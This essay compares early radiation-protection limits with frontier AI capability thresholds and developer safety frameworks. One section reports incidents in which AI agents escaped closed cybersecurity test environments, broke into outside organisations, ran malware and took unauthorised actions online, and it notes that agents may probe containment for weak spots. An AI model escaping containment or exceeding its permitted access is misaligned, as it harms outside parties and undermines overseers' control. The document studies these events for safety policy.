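# Setting danger thresholds for frontier AI before the harm is understood: what early radiation protection can and cannot teach

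## What radiation limits and AI capability thresholds are

A radiation limit is the largest dose of ionising radiation that a committee or a government allows a person to receive in a given time, such as a day or a year. An AI capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the developer of an AI model commits to having particular safeguards in place before it develops the model further or releases it. Physicists and radiologists began setting numerical limits on X-ray exposure in the 1920s, long before anyone could estimate how many cancers a given dose causes. AI developers began publishing thresholds in 2023 for disasters that nobody has yet seen, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. In both cases, people chose a level while knowing little about where harm starts. The radiation limits are old enough that we can also see what happened to them.

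### X-rays, radium and the units of dose

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895. These are penetrating rays of the same nature as light, which a vacuum tube gives off when fast electrons strike a metal target inside it. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity the next year, and in 1898 Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium, a metal that gives off radiation for thousands of years without any apparatus. X-rays and the radiation from radium are both ionising, meaning they carry enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. In living tissue, this breaks molecules, including DNA. The cell may repair the damage, die from it, or survive with altered DNA.

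An X-ray tube irradiates the body from outside, and the exposure ends when the operator switches it off. Radium in a sealed container also irradiates the body from outside, but swallowed radium settles partly in the bones and irradiates them for the rest of the person's life. Limits on radium inside the body are therefore separate from the limits on X-rays and are expressed as amounts of radium, in millionths of a gram.

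Early operators had no instrument for measuring the strength of an X-ray beam, so they judged a tube by what it did to skin, often that of their own hand. The amount of X-rays that visibly reddened skin in a short exposure became a rough unit, called the erythema dose (from the medical word for reddening) or skin unit dose. It equals roughly 600 roentgens, the later unit. That is a very large dose, and about three times as much damages skin as badly as a third-degree burn. The erythema dose was imprecise because skins differ and because the amount needed to redden them depends on how penetrating the rays are and how fast they arrive.

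In 1928 an international congress adopted the roentgen (r), which measures radiation by its effect on air instead of skin. The Institute of Medicine's *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* (1996) describes it as the amount of radiation that produces a certain amount of ionisation in a given volume of air. The exact figure is one electrostatic unit of charge in a cubic centimetre. The new unit let laboratories compare their readings, but it described the beam rather than its effect on a person, so later units measured the dose to the body. The rad measures the energy that tissue absorbs. The rem weights that energy for biological harm, because alpha particles from radium do more damage than X-rays that deposit the same energy. The modern sievert (Sv) measures the same quantity as the rem, and one sievert equals 100 rem.

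For X-rays, a roentgen, a rad and a rem are nearly equal, so one roentgen is about 10 millisieverts (mSv). Natural sources give most people two or three mSv a year. An erythema dose is about 6,000 mSv, which a patch of skin can survive but which would probably kill a person if the whole body received it at once.

### Harm above a certain dose, and harm by chance

Radiation injures people in two ways. The first is by killing so many cells that a tissue stops working properly, which causes burns, ulcers, cataracts and the loss of blood cells. Below some dose too few cells die for this to happen, and above it the injury gets worse as the dose rises. Specialists call these harms deterministic. A safe limit exists for them, and the task is to find the dose at which injury begins and stay under it.

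Cancer and inherited mutation start instead with altered DNA in a cell that survives. A larger dose makes such an event more likely, but it does not make the resulting disease worse: leukaemia after a small dose is as serious as leukaemia after a large one. The technical word for these harms is stochastic, meaning governed by chance. Studies of exposed people have not established a dose at which the chance falls to zero, and the committees that write the standards assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose all the way up from nothing. This assumption is the linear no-threshold model. In symbols, extra risk = *k* × dose, where *k* is an estimate that comes mostly from people who received high doses. With the value that the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) used for workers in 1990, a fatal cancer risk of about 4% per sievert, a dose of 20 mSv adds about 8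 chances in 10,000. (Inherited mutations are a weaker case. Experimenters have produced them in flies and mice, but nobody has demonstrated them in the children of irradiated people.)

Chance harms are also slow to appear. Leukaemia can follow exposure by a couple of years, but solid tumours often take decades. This delay, called latency, matters a great deal to anyone setting a limit by observing people. In 1925, a radiologist with healthy skin and normal blood was decent evidence about the risk of burns but hardly any evidence about the risk of cancer.

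As this became clear, the terms for the limits changed. Before the Second World War, committees spoke of a "tolerance dose", which they thought the body could take indefinitely without detectable injury. In 1954, according to the Institute of Medicine, the main American committee replaced it with the "maximum permissible dose", a dose whose risk people judge acceptable even though it is not zero.

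The table shows 65 years of whole-body limits for workers. The oldest figures are approximate conversions. Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist working in the United States, proposed a limit of a hundredth of an erythema dose a month, which is 6 r a month or 72 r a year, roughly 700 mSv. The 1934 limit of 0.2 r a day gives 50 r, or 500 mSv, over a year of 250 working days.

| Year | Source of the limit | Limit as stated | Approximate mSv a year |
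|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Mutscheller's proposal | 1/100 erythema dose a month | 700 |
| 1934 | International committee, later the ICRP | 0.2 r a day | 500 |
| 1950 | ICRP | 0.3 rem a week | 150 |
| 1958 | ICRP | 5 rem a year on average | 50 |
| 1990 | ICRP | 100 mSv over five years, at most 50 in any one | 20 on average |

The last figure is a thirty-fifth of the first. Some of the reduction came from discoveries of new harm, and some came from a change of mind about how much risk a worker should have to bear.

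### How an AI capability threshold works

The developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, put their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which abilities call for which protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a key part of these policies as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer responds in a way it announced beforehand. The developer names a dangerous ability, tests the model for it, compares the result with the stated level, and then either applies safeguards or holds the model back. OpenAI went through all four steps with its model GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026.

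To name the ability, a developer works backwards from a disaster. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines the threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. Google's list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes.

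OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the wording of the Critical level for cyberattack. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended real systems. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

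Developers call a test for such an ability a capability evaluation. It may be a set of automatically graded tasks, a trial in which experts probe the model, or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Google tries to give the model suitable tools and computing power during the tests, because people who later build on the model will probably do the same, and a model tested without them could look weaker than it is. Google runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model and checks later versions for material gains in ability. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, during expert-led testing, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits.

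Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement, because the test results are scores and expert opinions while the threshold is described in words. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires exploits in "many" critical systems but gives no number. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and tightened its controls on that basis. It then gathered more evidence and announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold, the company's first to do so. Google handles the same uncertainty with a safety margin. It sets "alert thresholds" to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which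 evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

The safeguards come in two main kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the protections the developer trained in. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model through trained refusals, monitoring and identity checks. In August OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new standard.

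OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published that account on 18 August. Its reasons included the Astra results and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company had released Astra by 4 September, about a month after the first warning.

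A capability threshold works somewhat differently from a dose limit. Exceeding the annual dose limit breaks the rules, while a model that exceeds a capability threshold becomes subject to stricter conditions and can still be released if the developer judges that they have been met. The decision therefore depends heavily on what the developer counts as meeting the conditions. Google takes into account what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few protections, Google judges that releasing its own model adds little danger. This is a judgement of marginal risk, the extra risk over a chosen baseline.

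At least one company has also loosened its promise to hold back. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The version that took effect in February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others continue.

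### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

An AI threshold can also be based on something other than a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes three main types of threshold by what they measure.

A compute threshold is a limit based on the number of operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can work out this number without testing the model, but it is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a small but capable model can fall below the threshold. A harmless model can also exceed it if it is large enough. The Frontier Model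 Forum considers compute thresholds useful at best as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. This describes the harm more directly than a count of operations does, but whether a model meets the threshold depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. Few capability thresholds contain numbers, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress would also meet the threshold if automation plausibly accounts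 for much of the increase.

A risk threshold states the acceptable harm directly, usually as a probability and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit, cites an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Aircraft engineers can work with such a figure because they have decades of records and know how the parts fail. The Frontier Model Forum sees no comparable data for AI and expects new kinds of failure. It treats capability thresholds as a compromise because they are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to it than compute is.

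Radiation limits long involved a similar compromise. A limit in roentgens a day restricts exposure, which instruments can measure, but does not specify how many people the permitted exposure will harm. According to the Institute of Medicine, the ICRP did not recommend basing standards on acceptable health risks until 1977, half a century after Mutscheller's proposal.

### Who publishes safety frameworks

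As of late 2026 at least twelve companies have published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI have policies too. Most of the frameworks followed a pledge that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They began as voluntary documents, but the EU's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, increasingly require them, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit those laws. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also cites METR's count that nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index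 Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks of the leading companies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The frameworks also change quickly, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's between September 2023 and July 2026.

### The question the two cases share

The OECD describes a discussion between representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, AI developers and officials. Some participants doubted that AI could have precise limits like those two industries use, because AI systems are new, keep changing, have many uses and have little accident history. Others objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it.

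The objection is partly fair, and the early X-ray limits support it even more strongly. Mutscheller proposed a numerical limit with no record of cancers to work from. OpenAI had to judge before release whether Astra had crossed a threshold the company had already set, though there was no record of what a model with Critical abilities does when the public uses it. In both cases, the difficulty is choosing a number or a verbal definition when nobody knows where the harm begins.

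## Injury reports and the first protection rules, 1896 to 1928

X-ray work had no official dose limit for its first three decades. Doctors and tube makers protected themselves by noticing who got hurt, working out what that person had been doing, and advising others against it. This method didn't require a unit of dose or a theory of how radiation harms the body. It worked fairly well against burns but much less well against cancer.

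### Burns in the first year

News of Röntgen's discovery of X-rays spread across Europe and the United States in the first week of 1896. In February, Professor Daniel and Dr Dudley of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee wanted to use X-rays to find a bullet in a child's head, and tested the method on Dudley first. They placed the tube half an inch from his hair and ran it for an hour, according to Sansare, Khanna and Karjodkar's *Early victims of X-rays* (2011). Three weeks later he had a bald patch two inches across. In July, William Levy asked a Minnesota physicist to locate a bullet that had been in his skull for ten years. The physicist knew about Dudley and warned Levy, but Levy insisted. He sat for exposures from eight in the morning until ten at night, and within a day his whole head had blistered.

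Journals soon began to collect such cases. In August the *Electrical Review* described H. D. Hawks, who had been demonstrating a powerful X-ray machine near New York and had to stop after four days because his hands were badly burned. The editors asked readers for similar experiences. G. A. Frei, a tube manufacturer in Boston, answered the next day. An employee who tested tubes for him had blamed chemicals for the itching and burning in his left hand, and Frei had noticed the same symptoms on his own hand. Neither man had reason to suspect the tubes until they read about Hawks.

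*Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) cites an 1897 report of a man whose work exposed his abdomen to the rays for two hours a day. He developed abdominal pain and diarrhoea, which cleared up during a fortnight in the country, came back when he resumed work, and disappeared again once he shielded his body with lead. The case comes close to being an experiment because his symptoms changed each time his exposure did. That makes it stronger evidence of a cause than most single cases, in which the patient might have fallen ill anyway.

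Nothing in physics or biology had led anyone to predict these injuries to people. Serwer (1976), in *The Rise of Radiation Protection*, a history of the field up to 1935, notes that several investigators had expected X-rays to kill bacteria, tested the idea in early 1896 and got negative results. The injuries were discovered by accident in the clinic. They often appeared unexpectedly late, days or weeks after the exposure, but on whatever part of the body had been nearest the tube.

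### Disputes over the cause

An X-ray tube runs at high voltage and produces more than X-rays, so people could know that the tube caused burns without knowing what in the tube was responsible. Doll lists the causes suspected at the time: electric charges, ultraviolet light, particles of platinum from inside the tube, chemicals in the fluorescent screen, and ozone forming in the tissues. Lambert, in *Radiation*, adds two other explanations, that some people were unusually sensitive and that the rays had no effect on the body at all. Anyone who believed either of these had little reason to change how they worked.

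William Rollins, a Boston dentist, later did more than almost anyone to promote protection, but his letter of May 1898, *Burning by Röntgen Rays*, called it a well-established fact that X-rays "cannot burn". He had burned his own hand with a tube so highly evacuated that it gave off no X-rays, and he took this as proof that the burns blamed on X-rays came from the electric discharge. The experiment showed that a discharge could burn, but it didn't rule out burns from X-rays. Rollins cited Nikola Tesla's remedy, an earthed aluminium screen between the tube and the patient. Thin aluminium lets most X-rays through but absorbs the least penetrating ones, which do the most damage to skin, so the screen may have protected patients a little from the X-rays themselves.

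The Denver physician G. H. Stover had a similar theory, that the burns came mainly from using the wrong kind of electrical generator. In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, a talk from February 1898, he complained that newspaper stories about burns were frightening patients away from a useful tool. As evidence of safety, he said he had stood with his chest a couple of inches from the tube about thirty times, for fifteen minutes each, and felt no ill effects. But he also blamed overly long exposures and tubes placed too close to the patient, and he was right about both. A doctor who followed his advice would have given patients less radiation, even though Stover misunderstood the injury.

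According to Doll, most doubters accepted that the rays themselves caused the injuries only after Robert Kienböck's experiments on rats in 1900, which Rollins confirmed the following year. During the roughly four years of dispute, case reports gave people good enough reason to keep their distance from the tube, but could not show which kind of barrier would work. Finding that out required an experiment that could block one suspected cause at a time.

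### Clarence Dally and the first cancers

Clarence Dally was a glassblower who worked on X-rays in Thomas Edison's laboratory. In December 1896 the engineer Elihu Thomson wrote to a Boston doctor, Ernest Codman, about two of Edison's workers whose hands and arms were so badly injured that they had given up X-ray work. A physician had apparently told one of them that his hands would have to be amputated if he continued. Sansare and colleagues think this worker was probably Dally. Dally lost an arm and died of cancer in 1904, aged 39, about eight years after Edison's laboratory had recognised the injury. He is thought to be the first person killed by X-rays.

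By then others had the same disease. In 1902 a German doctor named Frieben described skin cancer on the hand of an X-ray worker, and more cases followed, typically on skin that had been inflamed for years. In 1936 the German Röntgen Society put up a monument to people who had died from working with radiation. The society's members recorded a cause of death for 130 of the 169 people named on it, and Doll counts 96 skin cancer deaths among those 130.

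Radiologists learned from these cases that repeated burns can end in cancer. The cases also encouraged the false belief that anyone who avoided visible skin damage would avoid cancer, because the known cancers grew in visibly damaged skin. Doll reports that this was still the general view when the atomic bombs fell in 1945. A doctor could connect a tumour with X-rays if it grew out of an old burn on the hand that held the screen, but leukaemia in a radiologist with healthy skin looked like any other leukaemia.

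### From Fuchs's advice to the 1928 recommendations

The earliest protection advice was a response to injuries. In 1896 Wolfram Fuchs, who ran an X-ray laboratory in Chicago, advised operators to keep exposures as short as possible, to hold the tube at least 30 centimetres from the body, and to cover the skin with Vaseline. Distance was very effective because X-rays spread out as they travel. Someone who moves from 10 to 30 centimetres from the source receives about a ninth of the dose. The Vaseline was useless. Fuchs died in 1907, and Sansare and colleagues list him among the early victims of X-rays.

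Once Rollins accepted that the rays were dangerous, he proposed enclosing the tube in a shielded housing and devised a test for it. The operator placed a photographic plate outside the housing and ran the tube for seven minutes. If the plate fogged, the shielding was inadequate. Lambert, who credits Rollins with more than 200 papers on protection between 1900 and 1904, calls this test the first suggestion of a tolerance dose.

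Many operators ignored him and kept judging the "hardness" of a tube (how penetrating its rays were) by holding a hand between the tube and a fluorescent screen. Heinrich Albers-Schönberg, a radiologist in Hamburg, warned against this in 1903 in a set of rules for his colleagues. The German Röntgen Society issued official guidance in 1913, which Malone describes in *X-rays for medical imaging* as a one-page warning. British guidance followed in 1915 and, according to Meinhold in *The Evolution of Radiation Protection*, called for enclosed tubes, tests of manufacturers' shields, and an end to using the hand as a gauge. Doll doubts that many people paid attention.

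Serwer argues that the profession acted on protection mainly when it felt threatened by lawsuits and newspapers, and otherwise did little, even though radiologists were suffering much of the harm. The events of 1921 fit this view. Ironside Bruce, a well-known British radiologist, died that March, and the press began asking whether X-ray tubes had enough shielding. The Röntgen Society replied that journalists were better at lurid writing than at science. But the British X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee published detailed recommendations that year, and the National Physical Laboratory began inspecting installations. The National Academies note that the American Bureau of Standards copied the inspection scheme in 1927, on a voluntary basis.

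In July 1928 the International Congress of Radiology in Stockholm adopted the British text with small changes. The English version, in the Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray and Radium Protection* (1929), has 41 paragraphs. Many concern ordinary working conditions: at most seven hours a day and five days a week, a month's holiday, windows, ventilation and light-coloured walls. Others deal with electrocution, a real danger in an X-ray room. The central part is a table of lead shielding for the tube, from 1 millimetre at 75 kilovolts to 5 millimetres at 225 kilovolts. Paragraph 11 says that a fluorescent screen placed where the operator normally stands should show no appreciable glow to someone whose eyes have adapted to the dark.

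The recommendations contain no dose limit, although the same congress adopted a unit for measuring radiation, the roentgen. The effects they list are injuries to the skin and nearby tissues, and disorders of the internal organs and the blood. They do not mention cancer. They include advice that hospitals give unskilled radium work to temporary staff, for no more than six months each. Rotating staff is sensible if radiation does no harm below a certain dose, because it can keep every worker under that dose. But if cancer risk is proportional to dose, sharing a given dose among ten people instead of one leaves the expected number of cancers unchanged.

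### Why a pass-or-fail test could protect people

With Rollins's plate or the dark-adapted eye, an operator can check his protection without measuring the radiation. He needs only a detector that reacts to less radiation than would injure him in the time he spends there, and an agreed response if it reacts, such as adding lead or moving further away. Any X-ray department had plates and fluorescent screens. These tests also check the actual room, so they can detect radiation coming through a gap between two lead sheets, which a table of lead thicknesses would not reveal.

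For burns, this worked because a screen glows visibly in a beam far too weak to redden skin in a short exposure. But the rule's strictness depended on the detector's sensitivity. A faster photographic plate would fog sooner and so require thicker shielding, though people were no more vulnerable to radiation. The word "appreciable" in the 1928 test also left room for argument. And the screen showed only how strong the radiation was at that moment, so an operator who passed the test every morning for twenty years had no record of his total dose, which is what matters for cancer.

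### What injury reports could not show

Levy's fourteen hours in front of the tube showed that any safe level lay below the exposure he received. Each new injury from a smaller exposure could lower that upper bound. No number of injury reports could establish a lower bound, an exposure known to be harmless, because they left out people who were exposed but unharmed.

The injury reports also leave out how many people were exposed. In *A study of the cases of accidental X-ray burns hitherto recorded*, Codman (1902) reviewed the published cases and found 88. Sansare and colleagues give his yearly figures: 55 injuries in 1896, 12 in 1897, between three and nine a year from 1898 to 1900, and one in 1901. The fall could mean that X-ray work had become much safer, but Sansare and colleagues suggest that burns were no longer news and doctors had stopped writing up ordinary ones. Knowing how many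 people were exposed each year would help to decide between these explanations, but Serwer looked for contemporary figures even on the number of practitioners and found none. He does report that a single American hospital had made 8,000 diagnostic exposures by early 1901.

In 1897 a Dr Williams did give a count, reporting no visible harm in about 250 patients. That is better evidence than Stover's experience with his own chest, but still weak. If the true risk of a burn had been one in a hundred, Williams would have had about an 8% chance of seeing none. He also could not have seen cancers that would take years to develop.

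### AI agents that left their test environments

AI developers now have their own reports of harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into systems at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and that the internal model did most of the work. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete the test. The company paused some training and tightened its testing and monitoring, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026). In August OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident, which Forlini describes in *OpenAI, independent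 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted one from Anthropic, just as Hawks's burns had prompted one from Frei. Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and announced on 31 July, about a week after OpenAI, that its Claude models had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Malware from one model ran on 15 systems before it was removed. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, reports that Anthropic called this a failure of containment, unlike the OpenAI case, in which the agents escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

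A third case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during an evaluation. OpenAI describes two such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had given the agents internet access without telling them what they were allowed to do with it, and the institute says this may have contributed to the actions.

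As in 1898, people can disagree about the cause and still agree on some of the precautions. Anthropic, like Stover, puts much of the blame on the apparatus. That may be correct, but a badly sealed environment explains only how Claude could reach those organisations, not why it broke into them. Developers can seal the environments and write clearer instructions before the cause is settled. But they cannot tell from the incidents alone whether those steps will be enough for a more capable model, or whether they also have to change how they train it.

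Developers could use a version of Rollins's test on closed environments. Before putting a model into one, the developer would try to reach an outside address from within, and reject the environment if anything got through. This requires no estimate of what the model can do. It might well have caught Anthropic's problem, but it would probably have missed OpenAI's, since nobody knew about the flaw that the agents used. Unlike X-rays, a capable agent may search for weak spots in its containment, so an environment that passes the test can still fail later.

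The incidents are of the same limited use for setting a capability threshold as the early burns were for setting a radiation limit. GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in the British test, and OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical for cyberattack before Astra. At least minor trouble therefore starts below Critical, the company's highest threshold, but the incidents cannot show how far below. Developers have one advantage over Codman, because they can log every test run and publish how many went well and how many went wrong. But they would have to examine the logs first. Anthropic found its three cases only when it went back to look, so the earlier lack of reports was poor evidence that its tests were safe.

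## Limits drawn from workers who seemed unharmed, 1925 to 1936

Physicists needed people who had worked with X-rays for years without injury, and an estimate of the radiation they had received, because injury reports could not show that any exposure was harmless. By the mid-1920s they had both, because the better hospitals had enclosed their tubes in lead and physicists could estimate the weak radiation that still reached the staff.

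Researchers could not derive a limit from the earlier casualties. Hermann Wintz, who directed the women's clinic and X-ray institute at Erlangen in Germany, explains why in the League of Nations Health Organisation's *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931). Nobody had measured the casualties' doses at the time, and nobody could work them out afterwards, because poorly screened tubes had made one part of a room dangerous and another fairly safe. Wintz also suspected that developing chemicals, disinfectants and bad air had contributed to the injuries. The first numerical limits were therefore based on healthy people in modern rooms.

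### Mutscheller's hundredth of an erythema dose

Arthur Mutscheller published his limit in 1925. As Wintz describes it, Mutscheller worked from several typically good X-ray installations and calculated that the staff absorbed a hundredth of an erythema dose (the amount that reddens skin in one short exposure) in a month. The staff showed no injury, so he treated that dose as tolerable. He assumed 200 working hours a month, so someone at the limit would take 20,000 hours, or about eight years, to absorb a full erythema dose.

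It is hard to judge the evidence for the first radiation limit, because Wintz writes only of "several" installations and does not give the number of staff. Accounts also differ on whether the limit contained a safety margin. In Wintz's account it had none and simply described good practice, because staff in good departments already received a hundredth of an erythema dose. In some later histories, staff received about a tenth of an erythema dose a month without injury, and Mutscheller divided by ten to be safe. Wintz's account deserves more weight because he wrote only six years after Mutscheller, cited his article and built on his figure.

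The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert made a separate estimate in the same year. He proposed a limit of about a tenth of an erythema dose a year, or 60 r, close to Mutscheller's, which comes to 72 r. Neither man had records of staff followed for decades, so their agreement is not evidence about slow-developing diseases.

### From reddened skin to roentgens a second

A limit in erythema doses was awkward to use, because doctors disagreed about what counted as reddening. One definition of the time called for a faint reddening in 80% of patients, another for a pronounced reddening in a young blonde. To turn Mutscheller's fraction into roentgens, Wintz used the average from a circular inquiry by a researcher named Küstner. It came to 550 of an older German unit, or about 590 r, which Wintz rounded to 600. The rest is arithmetic:

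- 600 r ÷ 100 = 6 r a month
- 200 hours × 3,600 seconds = 720,000 seconds a month
- 6 r ÷ 720,000 seconds ≈ 0.0000083 r a second

Wintz rounded again, to 0.00001 r per second, which loosened the limit by a fifth. Nobody at the time would have worried about that difference, because the erythema dose was known only roughly. A rate per second was much more practical than a fraction of the erythema dose per month, because a physicist could measure it at the control desk or calculate how much lead was needed to meet it.

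### The League of Nations survey

The League's Health Committee had collected X-ray regulations from governments and asked Wintz to write a report on them. Walther Rump, a specialist in radiation measurement, helped him. Wintz compared radiation to poison, where a doctor needs to know what dose does harm and what dose the body can certainly tolerate.

Wintz then explained why the second quantity was hard to find. Doctors who treated patients with X-rays already used the term "tolerance dose" for the most that a tissue could take without visible injury. But even half that dose left the tissue less resistant afterwards. A harmless dose would have to have no effect on the cells, not even a stimulating one. Wintz thought that nobody could determine such a dose exactly, so he settled for one after which doctors could detect no change in the body with the methods they had.

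That compromise is reasonable, but it makes the limit depend on the quality of the medical examination, because a harmful dose can seem harmless if doctors are looking for the wrong thing.

The published estimates that Wintz gathered vary widely. Schechtmann wanted staff to receive no more than 1 r a month, because ionised air in the room might also affect them. Barclay and Cox had reported that one person received 0.007 of an erythema dose every day for six years without ill effects, a rate about a hundred times Schechtmann's limit. Chantraine and Profitlich arrived at a figure close to Mutscheller's. The table gives these figures, along with some doses measured in American clinics.

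| Estimate or observation | As stated | Rate, in units of 0.00001 r a second |
|---|---|---|
| Schechtmann's proposed limit | 1 r a month | 0.14 |
| Highest staff dose in surveys of Cleveland and New York clinics | 24 r a year | 0.3 |
| Mutscheller's limit | 6 r a month | 0.8 |
| Chantraine and Profitlich's estimate | 0.05 to 0.1 r an hour | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Wintz's own view of what was safe | rate only | 10 |
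| Barclay and Cox's single case | 0.007 erythema dose a day | 15 |
| An American radiologist who wore no lead apron | 5 r an hour | 150 |

The radiologist in the last row had normal blood. Wintz put an exclamation mark after the dose figure, since at that rate a worker would reach the international limit of 1934 in under three minutes. The dose may have done this person no harm, or a blood count may have been a poor way of finding the harm. If blood counts were a poor test, the normal blood of staff at far lower doses also does little to show that they were unharmed.

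### Wintz's tenfold margin

Wintz's experience as a doctor led him to regard 0.0001 r a second as safe. He nevertheless adopted a limit ten times lower, 0.00001 r a second, because he thought a general standard should err on the side of caution. He had derived the same figure from Mutscheller.

He had several reasons for confidence. Skin partly recovers between exposures. An erythema dose split over five days had about 35% less effect than the same dose given at once, and Wintz estimated that over months and years recovery would make radiation about a tenth as effective on skin. He also knew roughly where injury began. Under the poorer protection of earlier years, people who received about a hundred times the new limit had developed changes in their blood rather than skin damage. Skin disease, which sometimes became cancer, had followed only after years of still higher doses.

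This reasoning is decent for burns and blood damage, because the limit was set below both the dose at which injuries had occurred and a much lower dose at which doctors found none. It fails for cancer for two reasons. Recovery of the skin does not show that every surviving cell has repaired its DNA. Wintz also shared the general belief that cancer followed visible damage, so he had no reason to look for it in people whose skin and blood were normal.

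He then checked whether clinics could meet the limit. Measurements in his own treatment rooms showed radiation below 0.00001 r a second at every point measured, so no one could reject the limit as technically impossible. It also suited the clinics, because they already met it and would not have to spend money to comply.

The limit also matched the existing rules on shielding. Wintz calculated the radiation behind a lead sheet with a formula that combines distance and absorption:

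D = D₀ × e^(−μd) ÷ a²

D₀ is the dose rate one centimetre from the source without lead, *a* is the distance in centimetres, *d* is the thickness of the lead, and μ measures how strongly lead absorbs rays produced at the tube's voltage. For a typical tube one metre away, his limit required 1.1 millimetres of lead at 75 kilovolts and 5.2 millimetres at 225 kilovolts. The international recommendations of 1928 had called for 1 and 5 millimetres at those voltages.

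Wintz found the agreement between the old table and the new number satisfactory. But both came from the same clinics, so the table is not independent evidence that the number was safe. The agreement was also worse at low voltages close to the tube. Glocker and Reuss had measured forty times the permitted rate behind 1 millimetre of lead, 30 centimetres from an 80-kilovolt tube.

The formula also shows that, at 100 kilovolts, another 0.7 millimetres of lead cut the radiation to a tenth. When a tenfold safety margin takes so little extra lead, a committee can adopt it without first settling whether it is necessary.

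### The limits of 1934 and 1936

In 1934 the international committee adopted a tolerance dose of 0.2 r a day, or 1 r a week. Over the seven-hour day of the 1928 recommendations, 0.2 r is 0.0000079 r a second, almost the same as Mutscheller's 1925 figure of 0.0000083 before rounding.

The committee did not specify where to hold the meter. Some X-rays scatter back out of the body through the skin, so a meter reads higher on a person's chest than in the same place with nobody there. In Britain and much of Europe, people took the 0.2 r to include this backscatter. Americans took it to mean the dose in empty air, and most of those concerned with protection then felt it was too high. The National Bureau of Standards' 1954 handbook, *Permissible Dose From External Sources of Ionizing Radiation*, gives 0.1 r a day as the accepted American value from 1936 to 1948. The Institute of Medicine also dates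 this value to 1936, though some histories give 1934. The wartime atomic bomb project applied the 0.1 r limit to its workers.

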